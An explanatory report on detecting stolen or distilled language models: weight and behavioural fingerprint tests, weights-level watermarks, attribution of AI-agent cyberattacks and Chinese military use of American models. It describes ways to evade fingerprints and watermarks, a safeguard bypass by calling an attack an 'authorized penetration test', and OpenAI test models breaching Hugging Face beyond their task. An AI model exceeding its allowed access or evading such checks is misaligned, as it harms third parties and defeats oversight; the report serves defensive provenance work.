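Researchers define "independent" differently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as independent if their training began from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the suspect is independent of the source's entire training run. A distilled model isn't independent in this sense, because the answers it learned from depended on that run. So a match on the first test means the two models' weights have a common origin, while a match on the second could in principle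 come from distillation.

The choice of test also depends on the tester's access to the suspect model. The tester may have its weights, its token probabilities (the probability it assigns to each possible next token), or only the text of its answers. Some commercial services supply probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. Most tests also need the source model's weights or probabilities, so only the developer, or someone it trusts, can run them.

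### Comparing weights

Each layer of a model contains thousands of units that do the same kind of calculation. An engineer can shuffle these units without changing the model's answers by rearranging the connections to match. But fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, normally leaves the units in their original order.

Zhu and colleagues shuffle the source model's units many times and measure how similar each shuffled version is to the suspect. If the suspect is unrelated, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled one to be the closest match. If the original is more similar to the suspect than all of 9,999 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. A faster variant pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether paired units are in the same position in both models.

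One test, run on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had gone through another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from the largest Llama 2 model.

A thief who rearranges the weights can defeat a simple comparison. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found that one such change cut the ordinary similarity score by more than 93 per cent in all four derivatives it examined, but hardly affected a score designed to withstand the change. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for rearranged weights, which matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it works on models with different architectures and can locate the shared parts. It identified which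 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had reused in two smaller ones.

Weight comparison requires the suspect's file. Unless the rival publishes it or an agency obtains it, the developer has to rely on questions.

### Looking for the same mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a model is a copy the way a teacher checks whether two students copied, by giving more weight to shared mistakes than to shared correct answers. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use inherited variants to work out which text descends from which.

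The test begins with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The source model answers each one with the options in four different orders, so that a tendency to choose "A" doesn't distort the result. The program keeps questions on which the source model clearly and consistently prefers the same wrong answer and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. It then sends the best 40 to the suspect model, again in four orders, for a total of 160 requests. The score is the share of replies that repeat the source model's mistake.

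In one example, the source model was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions agreed with the source on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model agreed on only 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, which distinguish the two models much less clearly.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 published models. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. Its detection rate was 93.5 per cent in a separate experiment in which the suspect models had hidden instructions, played roles or looked things up in documents, as models in commercial products often do.

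### Looking for small preferences

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether one model derives from another. It uses prompt injections, which are pieces of text that make a model abandon its usual instructions and do something else. Each of the 300 test prompts asks for a random word and ends with a string of apparent nonsense. A program adjusts the nonsense until the source model is slightly more likely to answer with one word than another, such as "cat" rather than "dog". A model derived from the source usually has the same tendency, while an unrelated model would share it only by chance.

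If the suspect's service gives token probabilities, the tester can read each preference from one reply. If it gives only text, the tester sends each prompt 100 times and counts the words in the replies, which takes 30,000 requests in total. The team tried both methods on about 700 fine-tuned or compressed models descended from five originals.

### Scoring the suspect's answers with the original

In the TOPF method, the suspect model answers 20 ordinary questions about mathematics, logic, programming and similar subjects. The developer then runs each answer through the source model to find the probability the source would have given each token. A copy tends to write what the source would have written, so the probabilities should be high.

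The source model would also assign high probabilities to any clear, conventional answer. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, therefore score the same answers with three unrelated reference models. A small neural network, trained to recognise each model's pattern of probabilities, then classifies the suspect as closer to the source or to the references.

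TOPF's accuracy varies a lot with the source model. At a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, it detected every derivative of one Qwen model but only 54 per cent of the derivatives of a Llama model. It detected between 89 and 93 per cent of the derivatives of three models designed to reason at length.

### Using the order of the training data

A model retains recent training examples slightly better than older ones, so training leaves traces of their order. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a developer that keeps a record of the resulting order can check a suspect model for traces of it.

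Kuditipudi and colleagues take a large sample of passages from the source's training data and measure the probability the suspect assigns to each. Because some passages are easier to predict than others, they subtract the probability assigned by an unrelated model. Then they check whether the difference tends to be higher for passages that came later in the source's training. The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough passages it is very hard to explain by chance.

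The main advantage of this test is that its p-values are exact, because an unrelated model has no connection with the random order in which the source received its training text, even if it was trained on identical text. A widely used research model called pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposed to have been trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. Its answers instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10^-60, so someone had probably mislabelled the file by accident.

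If the suspect model returns only text, the tester can ask it to continue each passage and check whether the next token is right. A test of a model with 7 billion parameters, using one request for each of 3 million passages, gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a larger test, on 64 million tokens, would cost $179 at the 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model. But their calculation implies 56 million requests, about twice as many as Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and a rival that monitors its customers would probably notice that many. Another version of the test needs only text from the model that is found elsewhere, so it can be used when nobody can question the model.

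### How well the tests work

| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect | Requests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison, Zhu and colleagues | Weights | None | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | Text | 160 | Detected 88% at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Prompt injection, Hu and colleagues | Text | 30,000 | Detected 81–98%, with at most 1.5% false positives |
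| Prompt injection, Hu and colleagues | Token probabilities | 300 | Detected 88–97%, with at most 0.6% false positives |
| TOPF, Yang and colleagues | Text | 20 | Detected 54–100% at a 3% false-positive rate |
| Training order, Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities | 100,000 to 5 million | P-value of at most 1 in 100 million for all but six of more than 40 derivatives |

These figures come from the teams that invented the tests, and the tests don't always perform as well elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues ran the prompt-injection test on their own set of models, it detected only 7 per cent of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. They think many tests do worse when a service wraps each question in a hidden template that the tester didn't use when preparing the questions. Templates can't be the whole explanation, because detection reached only 14 per cent when both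 sides used them. A developer shouldn't rely on either team's figure. It can fine-tune its own model, put the result behind an interface like the suspect's, and measure how often the test succeeds.

The four teams that questioned suspects also tested only small models, with up to about 20 billion parameters, while frontier models may have trillions. Larger models may be easier to recognise by their training order, since Kuditipudi and colleagues found stronger traces of it in the larger models they compared.

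### Testing many models

Suppose a developer tests 200 models on the market that are unrelated to its own, using a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On average two will match, and the chance of at least one false match is 87 per cent. If the developer also tests one real copy, and the test detects 88 per cent of copies, the developer should expect about three matches, only one of which is likely to be real.

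To keep the chance of any false match to about 1 per cent, the developer has to divide 0.01 by 200. That gives a threshold of 0.00005 for each model, or one in 20,000.

Most of the tests haven't been shown to be that precise. The Stemma experiment had 672 unrelated pairs, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means six or seven pairs, and the sample is too small to measure a rate of one in 20,000. Hu and colleagues set their threshold by testing 13 unrelated models and assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. The threshold was 1.64 standard deviations above the average, which should produce about 5 per cent false positives. A rate of one in 20,000 would require about 3.9 standard deviations, and testing 13 models gives almost no evidence about scores that extreme.

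Two quick tests are also less convincing together than they seem. If each has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, both will wrongly match once in 10,000 times, provided their errors are unrelated. But models trained on similar data may produce false matches on both tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed how similar data can mislead an older test, which counts how often two models choose the same next token. Two models trained separately on nearly the same text agreed 80 per cent of the time, while one of them agreed only 77 per cent of the time with its own fine-tuned version. By the older test's method, the odds against such agreement between unrelated models would have been about 100,000 to one.

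A developer could use Stemma's 160 requests to screen all 200 models, then run the training-order test on the few that match. Kuditipudi and colleagues usually obtained p-values of one in 100 million, which is 5,000 times smaller than the threshold.

### What survives changes to the copy

A thief might fine-tune a stolen model, compress it by storing each weight less precisely, or merge it with another model by combining their weights.

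Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most fingerprints intact. When a fingerprint disappeared, the model had often deteriorated too. The Mistral derivatives that Hu and colleagues missed had lost about 20 percentage points on MMLU, and the three that the training-order test most clearly missed had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. A rival that steals a model for its abilities has good reason to avoid such damage. But most of these derivatives came from people who weren't trying to hide anything, and a skilled team might remove a fingerprint with less damage to the model.

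A rival that compressed a stolen model to fit on fewer chips would probably not escape detection. With text alone, the prompt-injection test still detected between 81 and 98 per cent of compressed models.

Tests on merged models have had mixed results. Hu and colleagues detected 64 of 70. TOPF failed on a merged derivative of one reasoning model, scoring it lower than nearly nine in ten unrelated models. That was a single example, but Yang and colleagues' explanation, that the other model's weights dilute the source's pattern, is plausible.

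Stemma's results assume that the rival hasn't adapted the model or its interface to evade the test. A rival could prepare for questions from a public exam, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using private ones. Hu and colleagues did test models modified to evade detection. None could be detected if the modifier knew the exact prompts, but 97 per cent still could if the modifier knew only the general method.

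The questions are hard to keep secret because the rival's service may record every prompt it receives. A developer therefore needs several sets of questions and should treat each as compromised after one use. Failing to find a match is fairly good evidence that a careless company hasn't copied a model, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence service expecting the test hasn't.

### A secret phrase

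A developer can also prepare for a theft by adding a watermark, which means training the model to give a particular reply to a phrase nobody would type by accident. The developer keeps both the phrase and the reply secret. If the reply is a random 12-digit number, an unrelated model has one chance in a trillion of producing it by chance. One request to each suspect model could then be enough to identify a copy, even if the developer tests hundreds of them.

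The developer has to plant the phrase and its reply before the theft, and Yang and colleagues warn that altering a model like this may make it less useful. Some methods limit the damage by changing only a small part of the model. The rival's further training could also erase the reply, and an insider who helps steal the weights might know the phrase. Once the developer has tried the phrase on a rival's service, the rival may know it too. Planting several phrases, and telling different employees about each, would reduce these risks.

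### Copy or distilled model?

Even a convincing match between a suspect model's answers and the original's doesn't prove that the rival has the weights. The rival's service may be passing customers' questions to the original model through a false account. A developer can check for this by sending the service an unusual sentence and searching its own logs for it.

Distillation is harder to rule out because a distilled model can pick up its teacher's wording, preferences and mistakes from the teacher's answers alone. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats finding modified copies and finding distilled models as separate tasks. *TokenPrint* (2026), an example of tests that measure only behaviour, describes a fingerprint that also works on models with no weights in common, so a match can't distinguish theft from distillation.

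An experiment in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) suggests one way to tell them apart. The source model had a recognisable pattern in its answers to school mathematics problems. The experiment trained new models on 1,000 of its answers, varying the proportions of mathematics and general questions. When 50 of the 1,000 answers were about mathematics, the new model showed the pattern in 57 of 100 test answers, above the 22 needed for a match. When 800 were about mathematics, it showed the pattern in 93, and when none were, it never did. The pattern never spread to answers to general questions.

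If this holds for larger models, a distilled model will resemble its teacher mainly on the subjects the distiller asked about, whereas a stolen copy should resemble the original on everything. The developer can see from its logs what the false accounts asked, and the campaigns that came to light in 2026 concentrated on skills such as reasoning and programming. The developer could therefore test the suspect model on subjects those accounts neglected. Close agreement there would suggest stolen weights, unless the rival had also used accounts that the developer never found.

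For the same reason, a secret phrase is good evidence of copied weights, since a distiller would have no reason to ask about it. A developer can also plant a sign of distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a subtle bias in a model's answers, designed to be easy for a distilled model to learn. If the developer adds the bias only to answers it sends to customers, stolen weights won't contain it, but a model trained on those answers may learn it.

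The developer should also compare the suspect with models whose weights are public. Companies often distil a frontier model into a base model they already have, and tests such as Stemma tend to match the suspect to that base. In Stemma's test set, for example, Zhang and colleagues count a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers as a relative of Mistral. If a suspect makes the same mistakes as a public model but writes like Claude, distillation is more likely than theft.

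When one company's model says it is another company's, that is weak evidence of copying, though people sometimes treat it as proof. The name may come from a hidden instruction. If nobody supplies other instructions, the standard template for one of Alibaba's models adds a line identifying it as Qwen, "created by Alibaba Cloud". A thief could change such a line in seconds, so a stolen copy of Claude may never mention the name. A model can also pick up the wrong name from chatbot conversations posted online or from another model's answers, so one that calls itself Claude may be an honest product with messy training data.

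### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A Chinese case from 2025 shows that an accusation of copying can be hard to settle even when the weights of both models are public. On 30 June, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, someone using the name HonestAGI accused the company of deriving it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The dispute was about whether Huawei had trained its model from scratch, as it said. Nobody claimed that Huawei had stolen secret weights, because Alibaba had published its model.

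HonestAGI compared the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that determine how a model relates the words in a text to one another. According to TMTPost (2025), the correlation was 0.927. HonestAGI also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which set out the accusation, alleged "potential fabrication in technical reporting" and suggested that Huawei had been under pressure to show what its own Ascend chips could do.

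Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations in its architecture. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said its team had followed the relevant standards when referring to other open-source code. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the website where it was posted, though an archived copy remained.

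Huawei's explanation accounts fairly well for the copyright notice, since programmers often reuse published code, and doing so doesn't mean that they also used the weights. But the explanation doesn't account for the correlation.

A correlation of 0.927 is strong evidence of copying only if unrelated models rarely score as high. Yang and colleagues later included HonestAGI's method in a comparison. At a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, it detected between 83 and 92 per cent of derivatives. With a threshold fixed in advance, it classified between 70 and 90 per cent of models correctly, depending on the source. The method gives some evidence of copying, but it is wrong too often to support an accusation of fraud by itself. Turning a 14-billion-parameter model into one five times as large would also be a more drastic change than the fine-tuning, merging and compression in that comparison.

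The second test by Zhu and colleagues would be more informative because it can compare models of different sizes and identify the layers they share. Anyone with both models' files and enough computing power could run it without help from Huawei or Alibaba.

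## What can be learned from text or cyberattacks when the model itself is hidden?

A state that steals a model will probably run it where no outsider can query it, but outsiders may still see some of its output. Propaganda has to reach its readers, an agency may intercept a report that the model drafted, and the victim of a cyberattack may have a record of the model's commands. A developer trying to tell whether its model produced this material can't choose the prompts, and usually doesn't know what the operators asked or who edited the output.

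### A watermark that stays in the weights

Most text watermarks would not help identify text from a stolen model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes one that the company is adding to future Claude models to comply with European law. Normally, when several next words would do equally well, a random number determines which one is used. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead, so anyone with the key can check whether a text follows the pattern. The watermark is not part of the model's weights, so a thief running Claude on its own machines could use ordinary random numbers and produce unwatermarked text.

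*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) describes a way to put the watermark into the weights instead. The method, Watermarking of Experts (WoE), works on mixture-of-experts models, a design increasingly common among the most capable models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

The developer secretly picks a random quarter of the model's vocabulary and three experts in the later layers. It then trains only those three experts, so that whenever the router uses one of them, the next token is slightly more likely to come from the chosen vocabulary.

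To test a suspect text, the developer runs it through its own watermarked copy. The router's choices depend only on the text so far, so this shows where the three experts would have been at work if the model had written it. The developer counts the listed tokens that follow at those positions (H) and compares the count with what an unmarked copy would have produced:

Z = (H − Σμ) / √Σμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the probability that the unmarked copy assigns to listed tokens at each position. Suppose the experts were active at 100 positions in a text, and μ is 0.25 at each. Text without the watermark should contain about 25 listed tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A text with 48 listed tokens would score 5.3, which is close to the average for watermarked text in tests on two models.

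Across eight models with publicly available weights, WoE detected 92.5 per cent of watermarked texts of 300 tokens (about 225 words), with a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. The table shows its results in harder conditions on two of those models, OLMoE and an older DeepSeek model.

| Condition | Detected, OLMoE | Detected, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens, model unchanged | 95.3% | 91.6% |
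| 100 tokens | 53.8% | 48.6% |
| 50 tokens | 32.7% | 25.1% |
| Model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Model fine-tuned for 1,000 steps | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Another model distilled from the watermarked one | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Text paraphrased by another model | 34.9% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning reduced detection mostly in the first 500 steps, after which detection levelled off. The distillation result is more surprising, because the new model was an ordinary Llama with no experts. It had learned to prefer listed tokens by training on 40,000 of the watermarked model's texts.

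A thief who knows the method could try switching off every expert that might carry the watermark. Doing so removed the watermark almost completely but lowered accuracy on standard tests by 5 to 6 percentage points. Paraphrasing is a much easier way to evade detection, since the thief only has to pass each text through a second model, without changing the stolen one.

A developer can partly make up for short or paraphrased texts by pooling many from the same source. If nine independent posts of similar length each score 1, which is no evidence individually, together they score about 3. But pooling posts by several authors weakens the signal if only one of them uses the model.

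Intercepted documents could be more valuable than propaganda. If an agency obtains a 300-token military assessment and the developer finds its watermark in the text, the two learn from one document that the rival has access to the model or something derived from it, and what the rival uses it for. A Chinese ministry would probably have the model write in Chinese, but te Lintelo and colleagues tested English web text and answers to questions. Watermarks are also likely to be difficult to detect in code, because it leaves a model fewer choices of wording. Anthropic expects its watermark to have a negligible effect on code.

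Finding the watermark wouldn't prove theft if the developer also serves the watermarked model to customers, because a false account or distillation could also explain it. The developer could search its logs and look for a second watermark of Anthropic's kind, which its own service would add but a stolen copy wouldn't, though nobody has shown that the two watermarks work well together. The watermark would be stronger evidence of theft if the developer had never released the model.

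### What the developer has to do before the theft

A watermark in the weights, like a secret phrase, has to be added before the model is stolen, which may happen while it is still in the laboratory.

The loss in quality is small. In the WoE tests, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points across five standard tests. Programming scores fell more, by 1.8 points on average and 3.5 for the worst-affected model. The text also became 14 per cent harder for another model to predict, which suggests slightly less natural wording. A developer that competes for customers on programming scores may hesitate to accept even a small loss to prepare for a theft that might never happen.

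Storing the unmarked copy, which the developer needs for the test, is a more awkward problem. A thief who obtained both copies could compare them and find the three altered experts, and a thief who stole only the unmarked copy would have a model with no watermark. The developer therefore has to guard the unmarked copy even more carefully than the marked copy it uses every day.

It could also give each data centre a differently marked copy, which would help show where a leak came from. But a thief with two of those copies could compare them in the same way.

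### Text from a model without a watermark

A developer that took no such precautions can still look for traces of the order of its training data. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues relies on models memorizing data from later in training slightly better, and two versions of it need only text.

The simpler version looks for exact overlaps. The developer counts how many eight-token sequences from the suspect text appear in each batch of its own training data, then checks whether matches are more common in later batches. Such overlaps are rare and mostly accidental, so the test needs a great deal of text. With a model of about 7 billion parameters, 640,000 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.3, which is no evidence of a connection. The median was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.00026 with 19.2 million, or roughly 14 million words.

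This version wouldn't work on a single document, but it might show that a large network of propaganda accounts relies on the model, provided the rival hasn't changed the model much. After the model had further training equal to 10 per cent of the original amount, even 19.2 million tokens gave a median of only 0.044.

The second version needs a few hundred tokens but far more computing power. The developer goes back to a saved copy from late in training and repeats the last part several times, with the same data in a different order each time. If the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under these retrained versions, it probably came from the original or a derivative. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, with only two retrained versions for comparison, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was 0.06 or higher in a quarter of the trials.

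Repeating the last 1 per cent of the 100-day training run in the earlier example would take 8,700 chips about a day, and ten repeats would take them ten days. A large developer could spare the chips for an important case but not for routine checks.

Further training can defeat this version too. In experiments with tiny models trained on children's stories, it stopped working after the copy was fine-tuned on 1 per cent as much text as the original training used. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, that would be 500 billion, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. Nobody has tested whether the same proportion holds for large models, but if it does, most thieves wouldn't evade detection by accident.

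### Three claims about a cyberattack

Someone who says that "Chinese AI" attacked a ministry may mean that an AI carried out the attack, that a particular model did, or that the Chinese state was responsible. A government considering retaliation mainly needs to know whether the state was responsible, while a developer worried that its model was stolen needs to know which model was used.

If an attacker responds to an unexpected error message within seconds with a new command that fits it, that is a better sign of AI involvement than speed alone. Speed is the usual evidence. In GTG-1002, a campaign that ran on Claude, the attackers sustained several operations a second at their peak, according to Just Security. But ordinary scanning programs are fast too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in February that the American government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted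 from new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

Investigators who have named the model used in an attack have usually had evidence beyond the attack itself. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the attackers were using its service. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in another campaign, the security company Hunt.io found 13 of the attackers' servers, with operator logs that recorded the use of Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro. The use of Claude Code does not prove that the attackers used a Claude model, because people can connect this programming tool to other companies' models.

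The same problem arises with attack tools. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers Chinese-linked hackers' use of two AI platforms, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported on 4 December that American officials believe ARTEX was involved in intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Recognising ARTEX doesn't identify the model inside it or prove who was using it, and the link to China is still only a suspicion.

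Investigators can sometimes link a cyberattack to a state without knowing which AI model the attackers used. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 linked a large increase in attacks to groups affiliated with the Chinese state. According to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model the groups had used.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

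In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had unusually good records of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face was confident that an autonomous system had run the attack from start to finish, but it did not know which model the system used. It suggested that the model could have been either a commercial one tricked into ignoring its safeguards or one with public weights and no restrictions.

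The real explanation was one it hadn't listed. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face while trying to solve an internal test of their hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that these were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. No state was involved, and nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

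OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach by finding credentials, not by recognising the models' behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led it to investigate one of its own tests, but it still saw no link. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the models had been using, and contacted Hugging Face again.

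Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack and OpenAI had the models, but they needed matching passwords, an account and a server name to link them. All this happened within a few days, and a careful comparison of the record with the models might have succeeded given more time. But a defender shouldn't count on anyone recognising a model from its actions alone. If a rival attacked someone with a stolen model, the developer would probably have no matching passwords, accounts or server names, because the rival would use its own servers and accounts.

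Recognising the model could even have been misleading. If an intelligence agency had identified an unreleased OpenAI model from Hugging Face's records, the obvious conclusion would have been theft. A developer has to rule out its own copies as the attacker before treating such a match as evidence that a model was stolen.

### Recognising a model by its habits

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a method for identifying an attacker's model from the requests and commands that reach the victim's systems. The method also tries to identify the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. It compares text from the attack with traces from known models, looking for habits that the paper calls a model's "accent". A defender can also set traps for the attacking agents. Agents told to conceal their identity named their models less accurately, but they still produced text that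 helped identify them.

*AgentTrace* (2026) tries to identify the model behind an agent from the steps the agent takes, and its experiments include models with public weights posing as GPT-4o. The method requires giving the agent test tasks. The victim of an attack normally can't do this, and the closest substitute is to set a trap for the agent.

Both methods need examples from the models they are meant to recognise. Outsiders can collect these for a model on the market, but only the developer can produce them for an unreleased one. A rival's further training may also change the patterns that identify a stolen copy.

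Even a clear match could come from a false account or a distilled model instead of a stolen copy. The developer can check its logs for a false account fairly easily, because an attack through its service should have left the victim's addresses and file names there.

### Do AI agents hide the state behind an attack?

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology thinks AI agents are making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the Chinese companies don't report criminal use of their products. The company that runs an American service may notice hackers using it, but investigators lose that source of evidence if the hackers switch to a Chinese model.

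One of his examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in early July. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream, which described the attack, couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible.

The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an "authorized penetration test". A state with a stolen copy would probably have trained those safeguards away, so their presence makes a stolen copy slightly less likely here.

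Lee's argument applies at least as well to stolen American models, which might also be more capable than the Chinese alternatives.

AI may also weaken an older method of attribution, in which investigators recognise a group of hackers by its usual tools and techniques. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) questions whether this method can still work when an AI agent can imitate any group while using the same underlying tools. Lawfare reports that the group SilkParasite is using AI to create more families of malicious software, which makes its attacks harder to connect. Exposing the group's tools would once have set it back considerably, but it can now replace them quickly.

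These are good reasons to expect investigators to have more trouble identifying the model, but weaker reasons to expect more trouble identifying the state behind an attack. TeamT5 could still link attacks to Chinese state-affiliated groups when it didn't know which model they had used. Someone still has to rent the servers, pay the contractors and receive the stolen data, and using an AI agent doesn't remove all the traces these activities leave.

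Lee describes a case in which the American authorities followed such a trail. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains used by hackers working for a company in Nanjing, whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group had been operating since May 2018, so attribution was already slow. The hackers had built their scanning system years before anyone could delegate the work to an AI agent, so the case doesn't show how investigators would cope with agents.

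## What do published research, procurement and hiring show?

An army that wants to use an AI model has to buy servers and find contractors and engineers, and some of its researchers want to publish. Anyone who reads Chinese and can find the Chinese military's procurement notices, job postings and research papers can learn in some detail what it wants AI for and which models it asks for by name. But nobody is publicly known to have found a stolen American model this way, and an army that had one would try to keep it out of such documents.

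### Research papers and patents

The best-known discovery from Chinese research papers is ChatBIT, a chatbot. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported in November 2024 that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built it from Meta's Llama. Six researchers from three institutions had described it in a paper that June, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

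Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, thought ChatBIT did well in demonstrations and outperformed comparable models. But Fortune (2024) noted that outsiders did not know whether the PLA used it, and Meta called the role of one outdated model irrelevant.

Meta released two Llama models of this size in 2023. It offered the first only to approved researchers, but someone leaked it, and Meta then let almost anyone download the second. If the PLA's researchers used the first, ChatBIT is an early case of military researchers building on leaked weights. Both models' weights were easy to get by 2024, so the researchers had little reason to hide where theirs came from, whereas researchers with a stolen copy of Claude would presumably not name it in a paper.

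In July 2026, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Reuters checked the findings and added two dozen cases, for a total of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies social media posts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so their published work probably describes unauthorised use.

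The total of 80 is less alarming than it sounds, because engineers also use distillation to shrink their own models. AsiaOne describes two such military projects, one to fit an image-processing model onto a drone and the other a target-recognition model onto battlefield hardware. AsiaOne doesn't link either project to an American model.

Some of Cheung's examples also need checking against the original papers. He cites one paper as an attempt by researchers to conceal a model's origins, but its title is about planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together, and according to his own footnote, the method hides the tampering. Three other footnotes seem to be mixed up, so the one for a paper on removing watermarks leads to a paper on classifying text.

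Papers also appear one to two years after the work they describe, by Cheung's estimate, so the ones he found describe experiments on the American models of 2023 and 2024. If researchers began experimenting with a stolen model today, their first paper might not appear until 2028.

China normally publishes patent applications 18 months after filing, unless the applicant asks for earlier publication, and it keeps defence patents secret. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes an application that a state-owned defence institute filed in December 2024. The institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence of every kind, including satellite images and reports from human sources. Such an application shows what an institute is thinking about, but the institute doesn't have to build the system before applying.

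### From one paper to a conclusion

A 2025 paper in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*, included in both reviews, shows how much an analyst can learn from a single document. You Gang and five colleagues from PLA Unit 96941 wanted a model that could summarise program code. They considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified material, according to AsiaOne. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung quotes their finding of "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

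An analyst can conclude that members of a Chinese military unit collected GPT-3.5's answers and trained a model on them. The evidence is good because the researchers describe both steps themselves, including the training, which developers' logs could not have recorded.

The unit's role is less clear. PLA units use five-digit cover numbers, and Cheung thinks this one may belong to the Rocket Force, which has the numbers beginning with 96. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Both could be right, but a unit that maintains missile software would want code summaries for different reasons than one that studies foreign networks.

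AsiaOne also reports that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that outside models were unsuitable for secrets. They more likely sent ordinary code to OpenAI and kept the military code for their own model.

A good test result doesn't mean the PLA has put the model to use. GPT-3.5 was nearly three years old when the paper appeared, so the paper doesn't show that the unit could copy the best models of 2025. The two reviews also don't independently confirm each other, because Reuters relied partly on Cheung's research.

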